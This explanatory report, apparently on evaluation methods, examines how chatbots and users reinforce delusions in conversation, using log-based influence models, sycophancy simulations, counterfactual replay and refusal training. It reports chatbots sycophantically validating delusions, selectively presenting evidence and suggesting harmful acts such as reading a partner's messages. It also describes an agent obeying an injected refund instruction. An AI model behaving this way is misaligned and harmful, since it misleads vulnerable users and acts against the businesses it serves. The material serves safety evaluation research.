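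- *t* counts only the messages of the party whose behaviour the equation predicts. For the user, *t* = 5 is the user's fifth message.
- η is the log odds that this message endorses a delusion, given the conversation so far. If the probability is *p*, the log odds are log [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)].
- α is the baseline, meaning the log odds when no earlier delusional message is having any effect.
- β is the strength of a pathway, or how much the log odds rise for each unit of its latent state.
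- *z* is the latent state, which starts at zero in every conversation.
- *u* is the impulse, the new input since the party's last message. For influence between the parties, it is the number of delusional messages the other party has sent in that time. For a party's influence on itself, it is 1 if its own last message was delusional and 0 if not.
- λ is the decay rate. A fraction *e*<sup>−λ</sup> of the latent state survives each turn, so the half-life is ln 2 ÷ λ turns.

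Each participant has their own α and β, which the researchers assume are normally distributed across participants. The decay rates are the same for everyone.

### What the estimates were

To test whether the chatbots' messages helped predict the users' messages, Mehta and colleagues fitted the equations with and without the chatbot-to-user pathway. The *likelihood ratio statistic* is twice the difference between the two fits' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each fit accounts for the labels. The statistic was 2,988, with three degrees of freedom because the pathway has three parameters (its average strength, the variation in strength between participants and its decay rate). If the pathway added nothing, the statistic would exceed about 7.8 only 5% of the time.

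The paper has two versions, which use different numerical methods to fit the equations. Nearly all the main estimates agree between the versions, but one estimate more than doubled.

| Estimate | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, user to chatbot (β<sub>*HC*</sub>) | 2.57 | 5.68 |
| Half-life, user to chatbot | 0.47 turns | 0.46 turns |
| Strength, chatbot to user (β<sub>*CH*</sub>) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
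| Half-life, chatbot to user | 0.80 turns | 0.81 turns |
| Average influence of the chatbot on itself | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Likelihood ratio statistic | 3,008 | 2,988 |

The user-to-chatbot strength is hard to estimate precisely. In the earlier version, its 95% confidence interval ran from −3.16 to 8.31, which includes both estimates and zero. There were only 19 participants, and the strength varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 3.77. The finding that users have a strong immediate effect on chatbots therefore depends on the least certain estimate in the table.

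The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, at 1.09 log odds, enough to roughly triple the odds of a delusional message. In the earlier version, the other three pathways averaged between 0.25 and 0.39. A single chatbot message influenced the chatbot no more strongly than it influenced the user, but its effect on the chatbot lasted about three times as long, with a half-life of 2.54 turns, so the effects of successive messages could build up.

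Under the earlier version's estimates, if a chatbot has sent a delusional message on every turn for a long time, its latent state settles at *e*<sup>−0.27</sup> ÷ (1 − *e*<sup>−0.27</sup>), or about 3.2. Multiplied by the strength of 1.24, this adds 4.0 to the log odds. With the average baseline of −2.56, the probability of another delusional message rises from 7% to about 81%, before counting anything the user writes. This would explain how an idea that a user raised once could persist for a hundred turns.

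Mehta and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's training is responsible, because a language model learns to continue a text to fit what came before. That is plausible, but the estimate would be the same if the chatbot kept making delusional statements because the conversation stayed on the same subject.

### Working out the decay by hand

The abstract's summary is that users' influence on chatbots is strong but brief, while chatbots' influence on users lasts longer. With the current version's strengths and half-lives, the two are equal after ℓ turns when

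5.68 × ½<sup>ℓ ÷ 0.46</sup> = 1.25 × ½<sup>ℓ ÷ 0.81</sup>.

Dividing both sides by 1.25 and taking base-2 logarithms gives 2.18 = ℓ × (1 ÷ 0.46 − 1 ÷ 0.81) = 0.94ℓ, so ℓ is about 2.3. The chatbot's influence on the user is therefore the larger of the two from the third turn onwards. A turn here is a message by the party being influenced, so the third turn after a chatbot's message is the user's third message after it.

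| Turns since the delusional message | User's influence on the chatbot | Chatbot's influence on the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full strength of 5.68 never takes effect, because the equation applies one turn of decay before the first reply. After that decay, a delusional message from the user multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, and a delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by 1.7.

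Both influences are very small by the time the chatbot's is the larger. At the third turn, the chatbot's message raises the odds of a delusional message from the user by 10%, and the user's message raises the odds of one from the chatbot by 6%. Much of the chatbot's lasting effect on the user would have to come from new delusional messages, which it sends partly because its own earlier messages influence its later ones.

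Counting only direct effects, one delusional message from the user adds a total of 1.62 to the chatbot's log odds over all later turns, and one from the chatbot adds 0.92 to the user's. With the earlier version's estimates, the totals are 0.76 and 0.92, so the chatbot has the greater influence, and the crossing point comes after 1.2 turns instead of 2.3. An evaluator shouldn't use these logs to rank the two parties, since the ranking depends on which version's estimate of one uncertain number is right.

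### Common causes and noisy labels

Mehta and colleagues present their results as statistical dependence over time, not proof of causation, and warn that unrecorded causes could affect the estimates. They had to use logs because an experiment that fed delusions to vulnerable people would have been unethical.

The subject of the conversation is the most obvious common cause. Suppose a user has two kinds of conversation, equally common and equally long. When the subject is a secret theory, 60% of each party's messages are delusional, and when it is work, 2% are. Nothing that either party writes affects later messages. Among cases where the user's last message was not delusional, the user's next message will be delusional 56% of the time if the chatbot's reply in between was delusional, but only 10% if it wasn't. The reply helps predict the next message only because it is a clue to the subject.

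The equations can't fully correct for this, because they give each participant a single baseline for all their conversations. A longer history would make the subject clearer, but the latent states fade within a few turns. A separate baseline for each conversation would help, although the subject can also change partway through.

Labelling errors can also make the chatbot appear to influence the user when it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot only ever copies the user, whose delusional periods come and go regardless of what it says. The judge model labels the chatbot's messages perfectly but misses 20% of the user's delusional ones, about the share it missed in the hand-checked sample. If it labels a user's message as harmless and the chatbot's reply as delusional, it has probably missed a delusion in the user's message. The reply then predicts that the user's next message will be delusional, because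 it contains information that the faulty label lost. *Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (2007) shows mathematically that noise can create an apparent influence where there is none.

Common causes are especially hard to rule out when a result runs in both directions. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) recommends discarding two-way links, because under its assumptions a hidden common cause can produce a one-way link only if it reaches one series later than the other. That rule would discard the main finding here. It is too strict for conversations, where the parties do respond to each other, but it is a reason not to treat the two-way pattern itself as evidence of a feedback loop.

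The very large likelihood ratio shows only that the improvement in prediction is very unlikely to be chance if the equations are otherwise right. With about 390,000 messages, even a small flaw in the equations could produce a huge statistic. Mehta and colleagues also used the same 19 people to fit the equations and to compare them. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Granger was disappointed that researchers mostly tested his idea this way, since he had meant it as a test of forecasts on new data. Fitting the equations to 18 users and predicting the messages of the nineteenth would be closer to what he intended.

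The sample is also unusual because all 19 participants had reported harm from chatbots. It probably leaves out users whose delusions faded after a chatbot disagreed with them. It is also hard to tell from this sample whether a less agreeable chatbot would have made a difference, because ten participants used GPT-4o for most of their messages, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight.

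### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

A rival explanation is that the users were already becoming delusional and just used the chatbot to write about it. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, radio and television into their delusions. They regard the chatbot cases as a familiar illness in a new form, though they think a system that responds may carry more risk than a film.

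The version of the equations without the chatbot-to-user pathway was meant to represent this rival view, and it fitted the logs much worse. But it assumes that a user's delusions have a fixed baseline and that each delusional message adds a boost that fades at a constant rate. Real delusions may come and go over days with sleep, stress or medication. If they do, the chatbot's latest message could improve the predictions without having affected the user. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against this simple form of the rival view, but only weak evidence against the view in general.

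One psychiatric case partly supports both sides. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who took prescribed stimulants and had gone 36 hours without sleep. She asked GPT-4o to help her find an AI version of her dead brother, so by the usual definition she introduced the idea. The chatbot warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and later that she wasn't crazy, and she was in hospital within hours.

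Her delusions went away with treatment but returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulants and again slept little. This time they arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues say the second episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role is "more coincidental than causal", but they conclude from her chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped the first delusions form. In this case, the chatbot's effect can't be separated from the effects of the stimulants and lack of sleep, which were present both times.

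Hospital records suggest that most such patients were already unwell. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. Raters judged that chatbot use had made a psychosis worse in 28 of them. They concluded that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and set off new symptoms in only three who had previously been healthy. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before.

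These numbers are evidence that chatbots don't often cause psychosis in healthy people, but not that chatbots make no difference. For 17 of the 28 patients, this was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychotic disorders who had used chatbots for ordinary purposes. People may be more susceptible early in the illness, or doctors may ask more questions during a first episode. The study can't test whether chatbots made anyone worse, because patients were included among the 28 only if chatbots were judged to have made them worse.

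### An ideal reasoner and a sycophantic chatbot

If the chatbot does contribute, there should be some way for its agreement to turn a suspicion into a firm belief. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated one. Their user is a simple program that updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the user starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

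1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to its current belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe gives that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer.
3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
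4. The user updates its belief as if the chatbot were always impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1. They counted how many users ever became at least 99% confident in the false answer.

Each reply that points to the false answer multiplies the user's odds on it by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each reply that points to the true answer divides them by 1.5. To get from even odds to 99% confidence, or odds of 99 to 1, the user needs 12 more false-pointing replies than true-pointing ones, since 1.5<sup>12</sup> is about 130 and 1.5<sup>11</sup> is 86. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)<sup>12</sup>, or less than 1%. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when the chatbot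 was sycophantic only 10% of the time.

The rise comes from a feedback loop. One sycophantic reply raises the user's confidence in an opinion from 50% to 60%, so the user is more likely to state it again in the next round and receive more support for it. Once the user is nearly certain of the false answer, it states that answer almost every time. A chatbot that is sycophantic in 20% of its replies will then support the falsehood in about 52% of them (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), so the evidence the user receives no longer corrects the mistake. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, whatever the user's opinion, and it misled fewer users at every level above zero.

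Preventing the chatbot from lying reduced the problem but didn't remove it. There is a 64% chance that at least one of two true pieces of evidence points the wrong way, and a sycophantic chatbot can choose to report that one. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how often, were also much harder to mislead. But when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies, these users still became certain of the falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy was easy to notice, and they became certain of the falsehood less often. A chatbot that selected true facts misled informed users more often than one that lied, probably because selection is harder to detect.

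Sycophancy is certainly a cause inside the simulation, because the researchers changed it and kept everything else the same. The result also proves that the loop can work even when the user doesn't reason badly. It can't show how often this happens to real people, or whether it happened to any of the 19 people in the logs. Real people can ask a friend or close the app, whereas the simulated user hears only from the chatbot. In the main version, the simulated user also calculates perfectly but wrongly trusts the chatbot completely.

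The simulated user always states the opinion first, so a label for who introduced the topic would be "user" in every conversation. Yet the rate of false certainty ranges from under 1% to 50% depending on the chatbot, even though the chatbot's only objective is to agree.

Experimental evidence suggests that something similar happens to people. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with the set 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how confident they were. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them a new example, and the researchers varied how the model chose these examples.

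| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chatbot's normal behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With no instruction to agree, the chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. Because the researchers assigned people to the conditions, the difference is very likely due to the chatbot's examples, which the logs alone can't establish. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot's replies can affect what users believe. But it used a five-minute number puzzle, which is very different from a delusion about a dead brother, so it doesn't show how much the replies matter once someone is becoming seriously ill.

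### Using the method in an evaluation

The same equations can describe any harmful topic, with "raises or approves of the topic" in place of "endorses a delusion". They need a lot of data, and both parties must bring up the topic often, so the method suits companion app logs better than a test in which the model suggests reading a partner's messages in 1% of conversations.

An evaluator who uses this method should first run it on artificial logs in which neither party influences the other. These should match the real logs in conversation length, how much the subject varies between conversations, and the judge's error rates for each party. If the estimated chatbot-to-user strength is 0.8 in the artificial logs and 1.25 in the real ones, much of the apparent influence probably comes from differences in subject and labeling errors. Mehta and colleagues don't report such a check, which would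 be the most useful addition to their study.

The results should include the change in probability at the first, second and third turn, because a strength such as 5.68 is easy to misread without its half-life. They should also include estimates recalculated with each user left out, one at a time. If removing one person halves the user-to-chatbot strength, the average describes that person more than the group.

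Most safety tests check how a model responds to a delusional user. Because a chatbot's messages can influence its later ones, Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a model can recover after sending a harmful message of its own. An evaluator can place such a message in the conversation history, continue with neutral user messages, and count the turns until the model corrects itself or drops the idea. Unlike the logs, this test lets the evaluator control what the user writes, so if a harmful idea persists, the cause can't be a user who keeps asking about it.

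## Replaying a conversation with one turn changed

Counterfactual replay is an experiment that tests whether one turn influenced the turns after it, which an evaluator can only tentatively infer from logs alone. The evaluator changes that turn in a recorded conversation and keeps everything before it the same, so a common cause such as the conversation's subject can't explain a difference in what follows.

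A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the evaluator replays the conversation many times and reports a rate, such as harm in 30 of 100 runs. To measure the effect of an edited turn, the evaluator compares the edited runs with replays of the unedited conversation, not with the original recording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of models playing social-deduction games, includes such control replays because its model's answers varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

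The main changes answer different questions.

| Change | Question |
|---|---|
| Redraw one of the model's turns from the same model | Would the outcome have differed if the model had happened to write another reply here? |
| Swap in another model from that turn on | Would the other model have done better from this point? |
| Replace one of the model's turns with a neutral one | Did the later harm depend on what the model wrote here? |
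| Replace one of the user's turns with a neutral one | Did the later harm depend on what the user wrote here? |

Redrawing a turn can make a harmful suggestion appear to have no influence. Suppose a model suggests reading a partner's messages whenever a user complains about her phone. If the evaluator redraws that turn, the model makes the same suggestion nearly every time and the outcome stays the same. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) explains that this kind of comparison measures whether a specific action mattered relative to what the same system typically does. To find out whether the typical behaviour is harmful, the evaluator has to replace the turn with something else.

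### Swapping in another model

For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues gave each newer model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. In the original logs, 86.2% of the replies checked for delusional behaviour showed it, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%, so about half of the 71-percentage-point drop between the original logs and GPT-5.4 came from the rerunning itself.

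Moore and colleagues expected a gap like this because they had selected excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second response to the same conversation will often be milder. They add that the reruns lacked the original system prompts and memory. The fair comparison is between GPT-5.4 and the rerun of GPT-4o.

Anthropic describes a similar test in *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025). Its models continued real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic points out that the test measures recovery from a conversation that has already gone wrong, not how a model would behave from the start. A model might do badly on this test even if it would never have introduced the topic.

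### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies replay to agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but the agent decided to do it one step earlier.

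To find the decisive step, the method works as follows:

1. Restore exactly what the agent had in its context before a given step.
2. Keep all the earlier steps, redraw this one from the same model, and let the agent continue to the end. Repeat this many times.
3. Score each outcome, and calculate how far the rate of bad outcomes falls below the original run, with a confidence interval.
4. Do the same for every other step.

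Redrawing an early turn complicates the test because every later turn depends on it and has to be redrawn too. In the ten-turn conversation about a girlfriend's birthday, the model first mentioned reading a partner's messages in turn 6 and suggested checking her phone in turn 10. Suppose an evaluator redraws each of the model's turns 100 times, with a simulated user writing the user's later turns. These results are invented.

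| Redrawn turn | Runs that end in practical help | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 2: suggests a weekend away | 3 of 100 | 97 points |
| 4: suggests a concert | 4 of 100 | 96 points |
| 6: mentions reading a partner's messages | 20 of 100 | 80 points |
| 8: agrees that it would be fair | 98 of 100 | 2 points |
| 10: suggests checking her phone | 99 of 100 | 1 point |

The harmless suggestion of a weekend away has the largest effect, because resampling it gives the model another chance not to mention the messages in turn 6. Shah addresses this with the *point-of-commitment* rule, which picks the latest turn whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here the rule picks turn 6, after which the harmful advice was almost certain.

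One weakness of the rule is that its answer depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 runs per turn, even the 1-point effect of turn 10 would be distinguishable from zero, and the rule would pick turn 10 instead. An evaluator should set a minimum effect in advance, such as 10 points.

Shah tested the method on artificial runs with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps determines the outcome, and the method identifies that step. In another, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. If both are redrawn, there is still a 9% chance of a bad outcome, so the two steps together account for 0.91 and each should receive 0.455.

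Redrawing one step at a time gives the wrong answer in this second case. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so its effect is the full 0.91. Redrawing only the later step has an effect of 0.70, so the two effects add up to 1.61 when the correct total is 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would pick only the later step, although both were necessary. Shah therefore adds a second calculation, the Shapley value, which divides the credit among the steps. It gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant third step almost nothing, for a total of 0.909. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but not that the method works on conversations, where one of the parties is a person.

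### Asking a model to read the log instead

An approach that takes less compute is to give a judge model the whole log and ask which step caused the failure. Shah argues against this, citing poor results on a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) and contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours in all labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automatic methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, which is the result Shah cites.

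Newer methods do much better than the earlier 14%. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) found the right step in 50.0% of cases. It first picks out suspicious steps, then gives a judge model only those steps and their surroundings. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reached 41.6% with a method that uses a model's internal activations. Both were less accurate on the longer, hand-crafted logs, at 31.0% and 33.3% respectively. ReCast also reached 91.4% on a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other logs from that benchmark. Reading the log is still unreliable for a new kind of conversation without labelled examples.

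Shah doesn't report a score for Causal Agent Replay on Who&When, and one would be hard to interpret. The benchmark's correct answer is the *earliest* error whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Shah's rule picks the *latest* step at which a redraw could still have prevented it. An evaluator needs the earliest step to find where the trouble began, and the latest to find the last point at which the model could have avoided it.

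### Replays of harmful conversations

No published study appears to have used Causal Agent Replay on harmful conversations. The closest experiment is in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression or mania held 810 conversations with nine chatbots. In about 500 of them, the researchers found the first reply that a judge model scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, and changed the conversation there in two ways.

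The first experiment replaced the user's message just before a chatbot reply with a calmer version, and the chatbot answered both versions. The calmer message made the immediate reply much less concerning, by about 1.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. The second experiment replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one, and both versions of the conversation continued with the simulated user. The safer reply made the chatbot's next reply less concerning by about 0.4 standard deviations, and a difference of roughly 0.4 points on the ten-point scale remained over the five exchanges that followed.

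This is the best evidence so far that changing a single turn by either party can alter a harmful conversation. It doesn't show that users have four times as much influence as chatbots, because the first experiment measured the direct reply to the changed message, while the second measured a reply that came after a further turn by a simulated user told to provoke unsafe behaviour. Each version ran only once per conversation, so the results are averages and can't identify the decisive turn in a particular conversation.

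*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) looks for the turns that explain a multi-turn safety failure, but it assigns credit only to user turns, so the model's share is always zero.

### Dividing the credit between user and model

When harm depends on both parties, an evaluator can divide it with the *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine adding the parties' real turns to a neutral conversation one party at a time. A party's Shapley value is the average rise in the chance of harm when its turns are added, over every possible order. With two parties there are only two orders, so the user's credit is

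φ<sub>*U*</sub> = ½ [*v*(*U*) − *v*(∅)] + ½ [*v*(*UM*) − *v*(*M*)],

where *v* is the chance of harm when the listed parties keep their real turns and any other party's turns are neutral. *U* is the user, *M* is the model, and ∅ means that both are neutral.

An evaluator could take the first ten exchanges of a recorded conversation, keep or neutralise each party's turns, and then let the model and a simulated user continue.

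| Real turns kept | Chance of harm in the continuation |
|---|---|
| Neither party's | 1% |
| Only the user's | 5% |
| Only the model's | 8% |
| Both | 40% |

Adding the user's turns first raises the chance from 1% to 5%, or 4 points. Adding them second raises it from 8% to 40%, or 32 points. The user's credit is the average, 18 points. The model's turns add 7 points if they come first and 35 if they come second, so the model's credit is 21 points. The two credits add up to the full rise of 39 points, from 1% to 40%.

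*SAVOIR* (2026) applies the Shapley value to single utterances in a dialogue and lists four of its properties. The credits add up to the total being divided, equal contributions receive equal credit, a party that changes nothing receives none, and credits for separate outcomes can be added.

On their own, the user's turns add 4 points and the model's add 7. Another 28 points appear only when both are present. With two parties, the Shapley value always splits this joint part equally, 14 points each, so the difference between the credits of 18 and 21 comes entirely from the difference between 4 and 7. Because the equal split is a convention rather than an experimental finding, the evaluator should publish all four rates along with the credits.

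The ranking also takes many runs to establish. With 200 runs of each combination, each credit has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the user or the model has the higher credit. The evaluator would need about 1,050 runs of each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point difference.

### What counts as a neutral turn

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took multi-turn tasks such as coding and maths, replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the neutral word "Acknowledged." and replayed the rest. Shortening the conversation did not explain the effects. When they replaced all the earlier replies, the average improvement was almost the same whether they used the word once or repeated it to match the original length (0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1).

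Replacing a single reply improved the final result in 63.7% of 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In two-thirds of these, more than one reply had this effect, so there is often no single decisive turn. Some of the improvements may be due to luck, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and compared each rerun with the original poor result instead of an unedited rerun. When they retested 60 of the largest effects, only 43 had the same direction all three times.

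The replacement reply "Acknowledged." is not always neutral. Replacing all of DeepSeek V3.2's earlier replies with it lowered the model's average score by 0.149. The same reply would be cold after a message about suicide and might make things worse. An ordinary polite reply is better for most conversations, and the evaluator should try at least two versions.

A stricter baseline is the best action the party could have taken. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two cars that collide on a snowy road because neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Their calculation assumes that a car whose real action is left out does whatever best prevents the crash. It assigns the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because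 the first was better able to avoid the collision. Mu and Najib do not present this as a measure of moral responsibility.

The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose the evaluator replaces the model's turns with protective replies instead of neutral ones, and this lowers the earlier example's 5% to 1% and its 1% to 0%. The model's credit then rises from 21 to 23.5 points and the user's falls from 18 to 16.5, although the recorded conversation is the same.

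### Standing in for the user

An evaluator can resample a model's turn thousands of times but can't return a person to an earlier point in the conversation. Scoring only the model's next reply avoids this problem because it requires no new user message. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) took this approach after fully simulated participants produced conversations that differed from human ones. It changed single human messages while keeping the earlier conversation fixed, and the effects held across four assistant models. However, a single reply can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

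Another option is to reuse the user's recorded messages, as Li, Li and colleagues did. Like a script, these messages can't respond to the changed reply, which can bias the result in a harmful conversation. If the evaluator replaces turn 6 of the birthday conversation with a question about restaurants, the user still answers that reading her messages would only be fair. The user now appears to introduce the topic, and the model's influence looks smaller than it was.

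Longer replays need a simulated user to stand in for the person, so the flaws of simulated users affect the results. The evaluator can test the simulated user on *held-out* human turns, which are real messages not used to build or adjust it. For each of these turns, the simulated user receives the conversation up to that point and writes 20 versions of the next message. A judge model labels whether each version escalates the harmful topic, and the evaluator compares these labels with what the person actually did.

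Suppose real users escalated at 12% of the test points. A simulated user that escalates in 30% of its messages will make harm look too likely. Even one that matches the 12% overall may escalate at the wrong moments. To check this, the evaluator can calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person escalated, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Predicting 12% every time would score 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, so a simulated user that scores 0.106 or higher predicts what a particular person would do no better than the average does.

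A human comparison is useful too. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports its simulators' errors in replayed persuasion dialogues alongside a leave-one-out reference from 84 people, which measures how well other people's responses predict those of the person left out.

Ratings of realism are a weaker test. Clinicians rated the simulated messages in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average, but a realistic message may still not be what the particular user would have written.

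Held-out turns are a limited test because they follow the replies the person actually received, while a replay shows the simulated user a different reply. The test should therefore include many real turns that follow replies similar to the replacement. Chat logs in which someone asked for a new reply and then continued both versions would be even better, since they show the same person responding to two different replies. Such logs are probably rare, and people who ask for a new reply may be unusually dissatisfied.

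### Cost and missing models

Replaying a long conversation takes many model calls because each redraw of an early turn requires regenerating every later turn. For a conversation of 50 exchanges, redrawing each model turn 100 times takes 127,500 model replies and 122,500 simulated user messages, before any labelling. An evaluator can start by redrawing only every tenth model turn, which takes 15,000 replies, and then examine the stretch where the rate of harm changes most. This can miss a turn that raises the risk if the risk falls again before the next check.

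Dividing credit among individual turns is harder because 20 turns have over a million combinations of real and neutral turns. Shah therefore estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of orders. The four combinations of user and model are enough for most evaluations of who led whom.

Redrawing a turn also requires the model that wrote it, along with the original system prompt and any stored memories. Developers retire models and sometimes change them without changing the name, and outsiders rarely have the prompt or memories. If the evaluator uses a later version of the model, the redraw becomes a swap, which measures something different.

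The evaluator can check how closely the available model matches the original by rerunning unedited turns from randomly chosen conversations and comparing the severity levels of the new replies with those of the recorded ones. The choice should be random because, as the GPT-4o rerun showed, replies selected for being harmful will look milder the second time even if the model is unchanged. Open-weight models are easier to work with because anyone can keep a copy. Shah found that a model running locally, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, reproduced its recorded steps exactly.

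## Whether refusal training prevents unprompted escalation

If a replay traces harm to something the model wrote unasked, the developer needs training that prevents such output. Refusal training can do this only if it teaches the model something more general than how to decline requests.

### What refusal training optimises

In its simplest form, refusal training uses pairs of a harmful request *x* and a reply *y* that declines it, often in a single sentence. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

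−Σ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. This makes the declining reply more probable after the request. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes its own replies and a grader scores them. The grader also rewards help with harmless requests, because a model that learned only to decline would refuse far too much.

The training conversations are mostly short. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of Anthropic's training environments in which the user's message usually contains a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, and the system prompt is brief or absent.

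| User's message | Model's reply | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Declines | Reward |
| Harmful request | Helps | Penalty |
| Harmless request | Declines | Penalty |
| Harmless request | Helps, and adds a harmful suggestion | Reward for helping, unless the grader also checks for harm |

The conversation about shoes belongs in the last row. If the grader checks only whether the model was right to help, a reply that recommends flat shoes and then fasting gets the same score as one that recommends only the shoes. Even a stricter grader can penalise only what the model writes during training, and a suggestion that comes up once in a hundred 20-exchange conversations would hardly ever appear in single-exchange training conversations.

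### Two views of what the model learns

On what we can call the *reaction view*, refusal training teaches the model to recognise a harmful request and decline it, so the model has nothing to refuse when the user makes no such request. Refusing would also be the wrong response to a question about shoes. The model should answer the question without adding advice to fast, and refusal training gives it no practice at that.

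A refusal normally comes at the start of a reply, but a model can also volunteer something harmful after it has begun to help. Attackers exploit this by *prefilling*, or writing the opening of a compliant answer for the model to continue. A model that has recommended the shoes and moved on to the tight dress has, in effect, prefilled its own reply. Its earlier turns may have a similar effect, since in the chat logs one harmful message from a model seems to make its next more likely.

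The *spillover view* is that refusal training makes harmful output less likely whatever came before it. The same parameters produce every reply, so a change for one kind of message can affect all the others. Developers also use preference training, which makes a bad reply less probable relative to a good reply to the same request. This acts on the harmful text itself as well as on the refusal. After thousands of comparisons covering malware, harassment and self-harm, the simplest change that fits them may be to make harmful content less probable everywhere.

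Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful replies to harmless questions about other subjects. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Narrow protective training might generalise in a similar way and prevent harmful replies that nobody requested.

Both views predict fewer harmful replies to harmful requests, so the usual safety tests can't distinguish them.

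### What refusal training changes inside the model

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters that a model needs in order to comply with harmful requests. They collected harmful replies from jailbroken versions of open-weight models and gave each parameter *W* the score

*I*(*W*) = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*,

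where *L* is the negative log-likelihood of the harmful reply. The score estimates what would happen if the parameter were zero. A negative score means that the harmful reply would become less probable. Orgad and colleagues set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except those that were also important for harmless tasks.

Removing no more than about one parameter in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful replies under several jailbreaks, and the models kept most of their other abilities. Parameters identified from malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The spillover view depends on a shared mechanism of this kind, because training that weakened the mechanism would reduce harm on many topics at once.

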